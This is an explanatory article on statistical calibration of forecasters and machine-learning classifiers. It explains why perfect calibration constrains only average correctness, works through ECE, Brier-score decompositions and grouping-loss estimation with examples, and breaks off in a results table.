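# Why perfect calibration does not give the probability that each answer is correct

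## What does it mean for stated confidence to be calibrated?

In statistics and machine learning, calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the forecasts come true. If a system answers ten questions with 70% confidence in each answer and gets seven right, it is calibrated at that confidence level. If it gets only four right, it is overconfident at that level, and if it gets nine right, it is underconfident. The same check works for a meteorologist who announces a 70% chance of rain on many days, and for a neural network that labels photographs and gives a probability for each label.

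Calibration is separate from accuracy. Alignment Forum's *Calibration*, a wiki entry for forecasters, compares two people. One chooses between two options, is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. That person is perfectly calibrated, though only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The other is always 99% confident and is right 90% of the time, so they are much more accurate but less well calibrated.

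Checking calibration also takes many answers. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 misses the outcome by 0.3 or 0.7, and only a confidence of 0 or 1 could match it exactly. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a passage the UK Met Office used to explain its rain forecasts in a similar way. A dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, but over many days with that forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them.

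### Given the input, or given the confidence

Write x for an input, such as a question or a photograph, and c for the confidence, the number between 0 and 1 that the system states as the chance that its answer is correct. The per-input correctness probability is

q(x) = P(correct | x),

the chance that the answer is correct given this particular input. (The vertical bar means "given".) It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 when the input does not settle the outcome: rain may follow one of two mornings with identical instrument readings and not the other. Whether the number makes sense for an input that occurs only once is a matter of dispute.

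Conditional accuracy is P(correct | confidence = c), the share of correct answers among all the inputs that received confidence c. Perfect calibration is the requirement that this share equal the stated number,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c,

for every value of c that the system uses. So q(x) conditions on the input, while calibration conditions only on the confidence that the input received.

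Silva Filho and colleagues' survey illustrates the difference with a small data set. A model sorts items into three classes, and for six items it favours class 1 with a confidence of 0.6. Only one of the six belongs to class 1, so the conditional accuracy is 1/6 and the model is badly overconfident. Two of the six share one set of features, and half of the items with those features belong to class 1. The other four share a different set, and none of the items with those features belong to class 1. So q(x) is 1/2 for two of the items and 0 for the other four, and the average of these six values is 1/6.

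The arithmetic holds in general: conditional accuracy is the average of q(x) over the inputs that share a confidence. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, an essay from the blog track of a machine-learning conference, has it as a formula:

P(correct | c) = Σ P(correct | x) · P(x | c),

where the sum runs over all inputs x. Calibration constrains only this average, which leaves room for a perfectly calibrated system to be wrong about single inputs.

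### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Nobody can check perfect calibration directly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and a test set rarely contains many answers with exactly the same value. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that no finite sample is enough to compute the probability that an answer is correct given its exact confidence. Evaluators usually get around this by binning, which means sorting the answers into intervals of similar confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and comparing the average confidence in each interval with the share of correct answers there.

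A reliability diagram plots that comparison. The horizontal axis gives confidence and the vertical axis gives the share of correct answers, so a perfectly calibrated system lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. A system can be overconfident in one range of confidence and underconfident in another. Each bin's marker belongs at the average confidence of its answers. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that placing the marker at the bin's midpoint can put even a perfectly calibrated system off the diagonal by up to half a bin's width.

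Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the share of answers that it holds:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf_b is the bin's average confidence.

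*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example in which a classifier labels nine pictures as cat, dog or toad and gets six right. With five confidence bins of equal width, the two lowest are empty and the other three give the following results.

| Bin | Confidence of correct answers | Confidence of wrong answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
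|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 2/9 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 4/9 | 0.028 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 3/9 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of about 0.104, so confidence differs from the accuracy of its bin by about ten percentage points on average. Most of that gap comes from the top bin, where the classifier is overconfident. The classifier is slightly underconfident in the middle bin, but the two errors do not cancel because the formula uses absolute values.

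A perfectly calibrated system has a true calibration error of 0, but it will seldom score exactly 0 on a finite test set, because chance moves the share of correct answers in each bin. With nine answers, this effect is large. The measured error also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and some evaluators prefer bins with equal numbers of answers over bins of equal width.

### One label, each class or the whole list

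A classifier with three or more categories outputs a vector of probabilities, one for each category. In Pavlovic's example, the vector for the first picture is 0.78 for cat, 0.12 for dog and 0.10 for toad. Calibration can mean three things for such a classifier.

- **Top-answer calibration** concerns only the largest number. Among all pictures whose leading label has a probability of 0.78, that label should be right 78% of the time. The machine-learning literature usually calls this "confidence calibration".
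- **Class-wise calibration** takes each category separately. Among all pictures with a probability of 0.12 for dog, 12% should show dogs, whether or not dog was the leading label.
- **Multiclass calibration** concerns the entire vector. Among all pictures that received exactly (0.78, 0.12, 0.10), the shares of cats, dogs and toads should be 78%, 12% and 10%.

With only two categories, these conditions are equivalent. With more, a classifier can meet some of them without meeting all. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a classifier outputs the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in six different orders, each equally often. Its top label always has a probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, and each class taken alone is also calibrated, because the errors in individual outputs cancel across the six. When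 the output is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), for instance, the three classes actually occur 0%, 70% and 30% of the time.

The probabilities on the other labels can matter in practice. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a driverless car whose classifier gives a 90% probability that there is no creature on the road. The remaining 10% might all be on "person" or all on "animal", and the car might need to behave differently in each case. Checking only the top label would not distinguish these two cases. Still, top-answer calibration is the most common version, and it is the only one anyone can assess when a system reports a single answer with a single confidence. The usual form of ECE measures top-answer calibration.

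### Brier score and AUROC

While ECE compares averages within bins, the Brier score compares stated confidence with the outcome for each answer. It is the average squared difference between the two, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the nine-picture example, the correct answer at 0.78 adds (1 − 0.78)² = 0.05 to the sum and the wrong answer at 0.92 adds 0.92² = 0.85. The average over all nine is 0.22, and the wrong answer at 0.92 accounts for more than two fifths of it.

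Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed, a property that statisticians now call being a proper scoring rule. His version added up the squared differences for every category, including both rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. The version in common use today is half of that. Brier illustrated his score with ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Both scores reflect calibration, but also how well the forecasts distinguished wet occasions from dry ones.

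That second ability is discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random confidences would give 0.5. The nine pictures yield 6 × 3 = 18 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 11 of them, so AUROC is 11/18, or about 0.61.

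Only the order of the confidences affects AUROC. If the classifier had halved every confidence, AUROC would still be 0.61, but the average confidence would have dropped to about 36%, compared with an accuracy of 67%.

### From rain forecasts to neural networks

The idea of calibration is older than machine learning. Silva Filho and colleagues trace it to meteorology and reprint a table that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920, with 123 rain forecasts in bins ten percentage points wide. Of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, for example, rain followed 8, or 53%. A reliability diagram plots the same comparison between forecast probability and observed frequency. The US National Weather Service began a nationwide programme of probability forecasts for rain in 1965, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts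 of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from the American results that weather forecasters could produce such forecasts "in a reliable manner". "Reliability" was then a common name for calibration.

Psychologists applied the same test to people's answers to questions. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) called a person well calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of correct answers at each stated probability equals that probability. Evaluators of AI systems now use this definition, which replaces "it rains" with "the answer is correct".

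Two years later, the statistician Dawid treated the idea mathematically in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. Dawid's forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events given a 30% forecast occur in the long run. Dawid proved that forecasters who learn the outcomes as they go, and whose probabilities obey the laws of probability theory, must assign probability 1 to turning out well calibrated. Dawid found this result awkward because real forecasters are often not well calibrated.

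A 2005 study found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested newer, more accurate networks and found that most were not well calibrated, with an ECE typically between 4% and 10% over 15 bins. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a much older five-layer design. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data, reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3% without changing any of its answers.

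The paper prompted much further work. Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics and estimates that researchers have proposed about ten new ones a year since. The paper's finding is now dated, and Lane cites later evidence that recent networks are among the best calibrated, but its way of measuring calibration remains in use. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) criticised ECE but noted that it was the default choice in both industry and research. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) described Guo and colleagues' study as the most notable in the field, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still includes code for computing ECE and drawing a reliability diagram.

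Guo and colleagues gave two examples of why calibration matters. A driverless car should rely more on its other sensors when its detection network cannot confidently predict whether there is an obstruction, and an automated diagnosis system should hand a patient to a doctor when its confidence is low. They concluded that the probability attached to a predicted label "should reflect its ground truth correctness likelihood". For a decision about one patient, that phrase most naturally means q(x). But the definition that follows in their paper, and that ECE estimates, conditions only on the confidence, so it averages over every patient who received the same number.

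## How can a perfectly calibrated system be wrong about individual inputs?

Calibration constrains only the average of q(x) over inputs given the same confidence, and very different values can have the same average. Suppose a system gives two equally common inputs a confidence of 60%. It is calibrated whether the true chances q(x) are 60% for both inputs or 90% for one and 30% for the other, but in the second case its confidence is wrong for both.

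### Why calibration fixes only an average

Take all the inputs that receive confidence c and pick one at random. The chance that its answer is correct is the chance for each input, weighted by how often that input comes up:

P(correct | c) = Σ P(correct | x, c) · P(x | c).

The system works out its confidence from the input, so anyone who knows x also knows c. Learning c on top of x therefore changes nothing, and P(correct | x, c) is simply q(x). (If the system samples its answers at random, x has to include the answer and the confidence that it happened to produce.) Substituting q(x) gives the average described earlier, written E[q(x) | c] for short:

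P(correct | c) = E[q(x) | c].

Perfect calibration requires the left-hand side to equal c, so it amounts to

E[q(x) | c] = c.

Perfect calibration imposes one equation for each confidence value, however many inputs share that value. If a thousand inputs receive a confidence of 0.7, a single equation constrains a thousand unknown probabilities, one for each answer being correct.

Medical statisticians draw the same distinction for models that predict a patient's risk of disease. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* separates the risk among people with the same predictors, such as age and blood pressure, from the risk among people with the same prediction. These risks can differ when the model gives the same prediction to people with different predictors.

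### One thousand questions at 70% confidence

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and states a confidence of 0.7 every time. Of these questions, 400 are sums it never gets wrong, so the probability q that each answer is correct is 1.0. The other 600 ask it to call the toss of a fair coin, so q = 0.5.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gives each answer a confidence of 0.7. It always gets the 400 sums right and has a 50% chance of guessing each of the 600 coin tosses correctly. The expected number of correct answers is 400 × 1.0 + 600 × 0.5 = 700, so conditional accuracy at 0.7 is exactly 0.7. The system uses no other confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, with a true expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. But none of the questions has a 70% chance of a correct answer. The stated confidence is 0.3 too low for every sum and 0.2 too high for every coin toss, and the average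 absolute gap is 0.24.

These errors don't show up in ECE because 400 × 0.3 and 600 × 0.2 are both 120, and the errors have opposite signs. ECE takes absolute values only after averaging within each bin, when the errors have already cancelled.

In a single run of this test, the number of correct coin calls would vary around 300 with a standard deviation of about 12, so the measured ECE would typically be about 0.01. That error comes from chance, not from the wrong confidences. With more questions in the same proportions, it would shrink towards zero, while the average gap would stay at 0.24.

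Other systems could answer the same 1,000 questions with the same accuracy and also be perfectly calibrated, yet state different confidences. System B in the table below assigns full confidence to half of the sums but cannot distinguish the other half from coin tosses. System C distinguishes all the sums from the tosses.

| System | Confidence on 200 of the sums | Confidence on the other 200 sums | Confidence on the 600 coin tosses | True ECE | Average gap between confidence and q |
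|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The three systems state 0.7, 0.625 and 0.5 for the same coin toss. Gopalan and Hu (2025) give a similar example about the weather in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. Two calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% chances of rain tomorrow without contradicting each other, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

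Gopalan and Hu also explain why no amount of test data would reveal that system A's confidence is wrong for individual questions if the data consist only of confidences and outcomes. Imagine one large stock of questions with system A's mixture of 40% sums and 60% coin tosses, and another in which every question has a correctness probability of exactly 0.7. Someone draws questions at random from one stock and records the confidence and whether each answer was correct. With either stock, every line of the record has a confidence of 0.7 and a 70% chance of being marked correct. No statistical test of this record could distinguish the stocks, and neither could ECE, which is computed from the record alone. A tester would have to look at the questions to find the difference.

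Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, built a benchmark from simulated cases so that they would know the exact probability of each outcome. One reason was that the usual test groups similar predictions and checks whether they match the outcomes in each group overall, which doesn't show whether the probability is accurate for each input.

### Calibrated, accurate and still wrong

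System A is a base-rate forecaster, meaning that it gives its overall success rate, 70%, as its confidence on every input. Few people would take that figure as a judgement about a particular question. But a system that varies its confidence can also give individual inputs a figure that is correct only as a group average. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) imagine a calibrated classifier that estimates the risk of cancer. Of the people to whom it gives a 60% risk, 60% have cancer. But everyone in one half of that group could have cancer and only 20% in the other half, since the average of 100% and 20% is 60%. The classifier would then understate the risk by 40 percentage points for the first half and overstate it by 40 points for the second. It could make similar errors at every other risk level between 0% and 100% and remain calibrated.

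*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration in a way that shows where such errors come from. If a system sorts inputs into groups, in any way, and gives every input the average probability of its group, it is calibrated, and every calibrated system can be described like this. System A puts all the questions in one group, and system C has one group for sums and one for coin tosses. A calibrated system can therefore ignore information that matters, as long as it gets the average right for each group it uses. In the paper's example, a system gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. The coin might be fair, or it might be one of two coins with opposite biases that the system can't distinguish. The system is calibrated in both cases, but its prediction is exactly right for the fair coin and wrong for both biased coins. This kind of error is usually called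 grouping loss.

A calibrated classifier can give the wrong probability for individual inputs even when its accuracy is as high as possible. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give an example with a classifier that answers yes or no. It assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7 in one region of the inputs and 0.2 in the other, so it answers yes with 70% confidence or no with 80% confidence. The true probability of "yes" varies within each region but averages to the stated number, so the classifier is calibrated. The true probability also stays above 0.5 throughout the first region and below 0.5 throughout the second. The classifier therefore always picks the more likely answer, and no other classifier could be more accurate on these inputs.

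For instance, half of the inputs with 70% confidence might have q = 0.55 and the other half q = 0.85. "Yes" is the better answer for all of them, so learning the exact values would not change any answer, but the stated confidence is off by 0.15 for every input. System A also has the best possible accuracy, since nobody can predict a fair coin flip correctly more than half the time.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues concede that their simplest constructions are unusual in practice, so they build a more realistic one that imitates the last layer of a neural network. The layer reduces each input to a weighted sum and turns that sum into a confidence. Inputs with the same sum therefore receive the same confidence, even if they differ in other ways. In the construction, the true probability q varies among these inputs. It is above the confidence for half of them and below it by the same amount for the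 other half. The errors cancel at every confidence value, so the network is perfectly calibrated even though almost all of its confidences are wrong.

### How wrong can the confidences be?

Because q(x) lies between 0 and 1, a confidence of c can differ from it by at most the larger of c and 1 − c. At 99% confidence, the largest possible error is 0.99, which occurs on a question the system always gets wrong. Calibration permits this if the system's average accuracy across all questions at 99% confidence is still 99%. For example, among 100 equally common questions at that confidence, one can have q = 0 if the other 99 have q = 1.

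Not every input can be that far off, because q(x) must average c. The average gap between c and q(x) is at most 2c(1 − c). This is because |q − c| is never more than q(1 − c) + (1 − q)c. The two expressions are equal at q = 0 and at q = 1, and the second is larger in between. Since q averages c, the second expression averages c(1 − c) + (1 − c)c = 2c(1 − c). The average gap reaches this limit when chance plays no part and the system is always right about a share c of the inputs (q = 1) and always wrong about the rest (q = 0). At a confidence of 0.7 the limit is 0.42, compared with the gap of 0.24 for system A.

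There is also a limit on how many inputs can have a low correctness probability. For any threshold t below c, at most

(1 − c) / (1 − t)

of the inputs with confidence c can have q(x) ≤ t. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let s be the share of these inputs with q(x) ≤ t. Each of them has a chance of error of at least 1 − t, so the average chance of error at confidence c is at least s(1 − t).
2. Calibration sets that average to 1 − c. So s(1 − t) ≤ 1 − c, and dividing by 1 − t gives the limit.

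This is Markov's inequality applied to the chance of error. In *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, Colombo (2026) uses the same argument for conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees how often, on average, the set contains the true label.

With t = 0.5, the formula limits the share of answers that have at most a 50% chance of being correct. With t = 0, it limits the share that are certain to be wrong.

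| Confidence | Largest error on one input | Largest average gap | Largest share with q ≤ 0.5 | Largest share with q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 2% | 1% |

System A reaches the limit of 60%, because 600 of its 1,000 answers are coin flips. At 99% confidence, no more than 2% of the answers can be coin flips or worse. Calibration therefore constrains the individual probabilities only slightly at middling confidence, but a good deal near 0 or 1. At a confidence of exactly 0 or 1 it determines them, because probabilities can average 0 or 1 only if they all equal that average.

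However, the limits at high confidence are sensitive to small errors in calibration. If a system states 99% confidence but is right 98% of the time, the average chance of error is 2% instead of 1%, and up to 4% of those answers, instead of 2%, can have only a 50% chance of being right.

The limits also do not identify the inputs in question. Suppose 1% of the patients who receive a 99% confidence share a rare condition. The system could be wrong about every one of them and still be perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu similarly worry that a model that predicts disease might be calibrated for the general population but not for patients with a particular medical history, who are too few to affect the overall calibration error much.

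Knowing the variance of q(x) would tighten the limit, and Colombo derives a version that uses it. For example, if q(x) had an average of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.03, at most about 0.4% of the inputs could have q(x) ≤ 0.5. But a calibration test measures only the average of q(x), not its variance.

### If every confidence is right, calibration follows

Conversely, if every input x has a correctness probability q(x) and a system reports q(x) as its confidence, the system is perfectly calibrated. For every confidence value c, all the inputs with that confidence have q(x) = c, so their average correctness probability is also c. System C is an example.

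Calibration is necessary but not sufficient for giving the true probability for each input. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes it as "strictly weaker" than Bayes optimality, the technical term for this property. A calibration test can therefore show that a system's confidences are wrong, but not that they are right. If answers at 90% confidence are correct only 75% of the time in a large enough sample, some of those confidences must be too high. If they are correct 90% of the time, the individual confidences could still be wrong.

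*A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, a medical statistics paper by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, ranks calibration requirements from weakest to strongest. The weakest, "mean calibration", requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall rate of the event. The strongest, "strong calibration", requires the correct risk for every combination of predictors, which the paper describes as utopian.

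### How published definitions blur the difference

Machine-learning papers usually just say "calibrated", and many readers take this to mean that each confidence is the true probability for its input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this a common confusion and trace it to three sources in the literature.

The term "posterior probability" is ambiguous. It can mean the true probability of a label given the input or the number that a classifier outputs, so a sentence about "calibrated posterior probabilities" could be about either.

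Some plain-English definitions of calibration are also incorrect. Kuhn and Johnson write in *Applied Predictive Modeling* (2013) that for good calibration "the probabilities must effectively reflect the true likelihood of the event of interest". Gupta and colleagues (2020) call a classifier calibrated if its probabilities "match the true probabilities of correct class assignments". Garcin and Stéphan (2021), writing about credit scoring, describe calibration techniques as mapping predicted probabilities "to the true ones". Some of these phrases could be defended, since conditional accuracy, the probability of a correct answer given the confidence, is also a true probability. But the definitions omit what the probability is conditional on, and a reader thinking of one patient or one loan will assume it is conditional on everything known about that case.

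The confusion can also follow a correct definition of calibration. In a 2016 encyclopedia article, Flach gives one but then infers that a calibrated classifier "approximates, in some sense, the class posterior". Perez-Lebel and colleagues object that this assumes a group's average is close to its members' values, which the definition does not guarantee.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) use similar wording in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where they describe well-calibrated confidence as a model's ability to "faithfully report the probability that it is correct". They add that this is conditional on the model's own limitations, which brings the description closer to the formal definition. But a user thinking of one answer will probably understand it as q(x).

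Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, write that a well-calibrated model "should be highly confident only when it is correct". This describes discrimination. Taken literally, it conflicts with calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong on a tenth of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence.

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) define calibration clearly, calling it a "population-level property" and giving an example much like system A, but they misapply it in their introduction. There they compare two models that are each right 90% of the time and argue that the one whose confidence tracks its correctness is more useful because "its 10% errors are flagged". They attribute this difference to calibration, but a model that is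 right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated and flag none of its errors.

The essay from ICLR Blogposts adds that the word "overconfident" is also confusing, because in everyday speech it describes someone's confidence about a particular situation, while in a reliability diagram it describes all the answers at a given confidence. The essay quotes an example from *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* in which a dark-skinned person has a 40% risk of cancer, but a model is 98% confident that they do not have it. The model is overconfident about this person, whose chance of being free of cancer is 60%. A perfectly calibrated model could still make this error, since by the limit above, up to 0.02 / 0.4 = 5% of the people who receive a 98% confidence from it could be in the same position.

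## How can the error that calibration hides be measured?

Errors that cancel in ECE still raise the Brier score. System A, which gives sums and coin tosses the same 70% confidence, has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while System C, which gives them different confidences, has an expected score of 0.15. However, a system with 70% confidence in every answer would also score 0.21 if each answer really had a 70% chance of being correct, so measuring the hidden error requires separating it from the part of the score that is due to chance.

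### Three parts of the Brier score

Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, split the expected score into three losses. Write a for the conditional accuracy at confidence c, and q for q(x). Then

Brier score = E[(c − a)²] + E[(a − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)].

- **Calibration loss**, E[(c − a)²], is the average squared difference between confidence and conditional accuracy. It is 0 for a perfectly calibrated system.
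- **Grouping loss**, E[(a − q)²], is the average squared difference between conditional accuracy and the correctness probability of each input.
- **Irreducible loss**, E[q(1 − q)], is the part due to chance, which remains even if every confidence equals q(x).

To derive this, let y be the outcome (1 or 0) and write the error c − y as (c − a) + (a − q) + (q − y). Squaring the sum gives the three squares plus cross terms that average to zero. For a given input, y averages q, so q − y averages zero. For a given confidence, q averages a, so a − q also averages zero.

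System A has no calibration loss. Its conditional accuracy is 0.7, while q is 1.0 for the sums (40% of the questions) and 0.5 for the coin tosses (60%), so its grouping loss is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06. Its irreducible loss comes entirely from the coin tosses and is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The total loss is 0 + 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.21.

Since a is the average of q among inputs with the same confidence, grouping loss is the variance of q(x) at each confidence, averaged over all the confidences used. It is 0 only if inputs with equal confidence have equal correctness probabilities. For a perfectly calibrated system, the square root of grouping loss is the typical gap between confidence and q(x). This gap is about 0.24 for system A.

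Kull and Flach illustrate the formula with eight items and a model that is also miscalibrated. The model gives four items a 0.9 probability of belonging to class 1 and the other four 0.3. The true shares of class 1 in the two groups are 0.75 and 0.5. On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, which is half the version in their paper, the model's score of 0.25 consists of about 0.031 calibration loss, 0.031 grouping loss and 0.188 irreducible loss. A second model gives the second group 0.4 instead of 0.3. This roughly halves the calibration loss, to 0.016, but the grouping loss stays the same because the items in each group still share one prediction.

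The decomposition holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, including log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to the actual outcome. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show that under log-loss, grouping loss is the information about the outcome that is in the input but not in the confidence. They also point out that which loss is irreducible depends on what counts as the input. A coin toss is pure chance to a system that reads only the question, but perhaps not to one that also has a film of the coin leaving the hand. If x included the film, some of the irreducible loss would become grouping loss.

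### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Meteorologists had an older way to split the score. Allan Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) also has three terms:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty is m(1 − m), where m is the overall success rate, and equals the score of a base-rate forecaster. Resolution is the average squared difference between conditional accuracy and m, so it is higher when a system sorts answers into groups with different success rates. Reliability is calibration loss, so lower is better despite the name. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this decomposition to all proper scores.

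The table shows both decompositions for the three systems that answer the same 1,000 questions. System B gives a confidence of 1 to half of the sums and 0.625 to every other question. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three systems.

| System | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0600 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.2100 |
| B | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |
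| C | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.0600 | 0.1500 |

In every row, resolution and grouping loss add up to 0.06, the variance of q(x) over all the questions. Resolution is the part of this variance that the confidences capture, and grouping loss is the part they miss.

An evaluator can estimate Murphy's terms from confidences and outcomes alone. These terms do not give the grouping loss of a single system, because the total variance of q(x) is unknown, but they do give the difference in grouping loss between two systems that produce the same answers. System B's resolution is 0.0225 higher than system A's, so its grouping loss must be 0.0225 lower, whatever the values of q(x).

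### Estimating grouping loss by comparing regions

An evaluator usually sees only one outcome per input, which is too little to determine q(x). But the evaluator can measure the accuracy of a group of inputs, and if two groups with the same confidence differ in accuracy, q(x) must vary among inputs with that confidence. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used this to build a five-step estimator.

1. Divide the test data into two halves and sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, typically 15.
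2. Within each bin, use the first half to find regions of inputs where accuracy differs. The researchers fit a decision tree, which splits the inputs repeatedly according to one feature at a time. For a neural network, these features are the values in its second-to-last layer.
3. Use the second half to measure accuracy in each region, and calculate how far the regions are from the accuracy of the whole bin: Σ (n_j / n) · (acc_j − acc)², where n_j is the number of answers in region j and n the number in the bin. Fresh data are necessary because a tree will also pick up accidental differences in the data it was fitted to.
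4. Subtract the differences that chance alone would produce.
5. Subtract the differences that come from putting unequal confidences into one bin.

If the tree separated system A's sums perfectly from the coin tosses, step 3 would give the full 0.06. Suppose instead that one region contains 300 sums and 100 tosses and the other contains 100 sums and 500 tosses. The expected accuracies are 87.5% and 58.3%, and the result is 0.4 × 0.175² + 0.6 × 0.117² = 0.020. The calculation misses the other 0.040, which comes from variation within the two regions. The method therefore gives a lower bound on grouping loss, and better regions bring the bound closer to the true value.

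The correction in step 4 matters most when regions are small. Suppose 1,000 answers all have q = 0.7 and are split at random into 100 regions of ten. There is no grouping loss, but by chance some regions will have six correct answers and others eight or nine. Step 3 would give about 0.021 on average, slightly more than the real effect in the last example. To remove this bias, the researchers estimate the sampling variance of each region's accuracy from the data and subtract the total, after allowing for the variance of the bin's own accuracy.

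Step 5 corrects for another false signal, which comes from differences in confidence within a bin. Half the answers in a bin might have a confidence of 0.6 and the other half 0.8, each exactly right for every input. A tree could separate the two halves and find a variance in accuracy of 0.01, even though no two inputs with equal confidence differ in q(x). The researchers fit a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence and subtract the curve's variance within each bin. For a calibrated system and 15 bins of equal width, this correction is at most about 0.001, but it can be much larger for a miscalibrated system.

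Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a known grouping loss. With enough bins and small enough regions, the lower bound was close to the true value, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high. They suggest aiming for about a dozen answers per region.

### Why there is no matching upper bound

An upper bound would have to limit the variation inside each region, and the outcomes give little information about that variation. The region with 87.5% accuracy could consist of 300 sums and 100 coin tosses, of 400 questions that each have an 87.5% chance of a correct answer, or of 350 questions that the system always gets right and 50 that it always gets wrong. Smaller regions might distinguish these possibilities in some cases, but repeated division ends with regions of one input and one outcome, and a single outcome is compatible with any q(x) strictly between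 0 and 1.

Grouping loss has an upper bound, but it is too high to be very useful. Grouping loss and irreducible loss add up to the average of a(1 − a), so grouping loss cannot exceed that average. For system A, the average is 0.21, and grouping loss would equal it if every answer were certain to be right or certain to be wrong. An evaluator who found the two imperfect regions above could conclude only that the grouping loss is between 0.02 and 0.21.

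A high estimate is therefore evidence that a system's confidences are wrong for individual inputs, while an estimate of 0 may mean only that the tree found no useful regions. This is why Perez-Lebel and colleagues recommend using their bound to reject models, and say that identifying models without grouping loss would require an upper bound. Johnson and colleagues also say that grouping loss is hard to bound from above. Several independent outcomes for the same input would help, and Johnson and colleagues' method trains a model to predict pairs of such outcomes.

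### Grouping loss in vision and language networks

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the estimator to networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. One test set was ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images of paintings, toys, origami and other renditions of 200 of those categories. They measured top-answer calibration before and after recalibrating the confidences with isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy.

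They also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic. Its training covered five of the ten topics in a collection of Yahoo questions, and they tested it separately on those five and on the other five. The table gives some of the results before and after recalibration. All the grouping losses are estimated lower bounds.

| Network and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss |
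|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, renditions | 29.0% | 0.017 → 0.000 | 0.036 → 0.039 |
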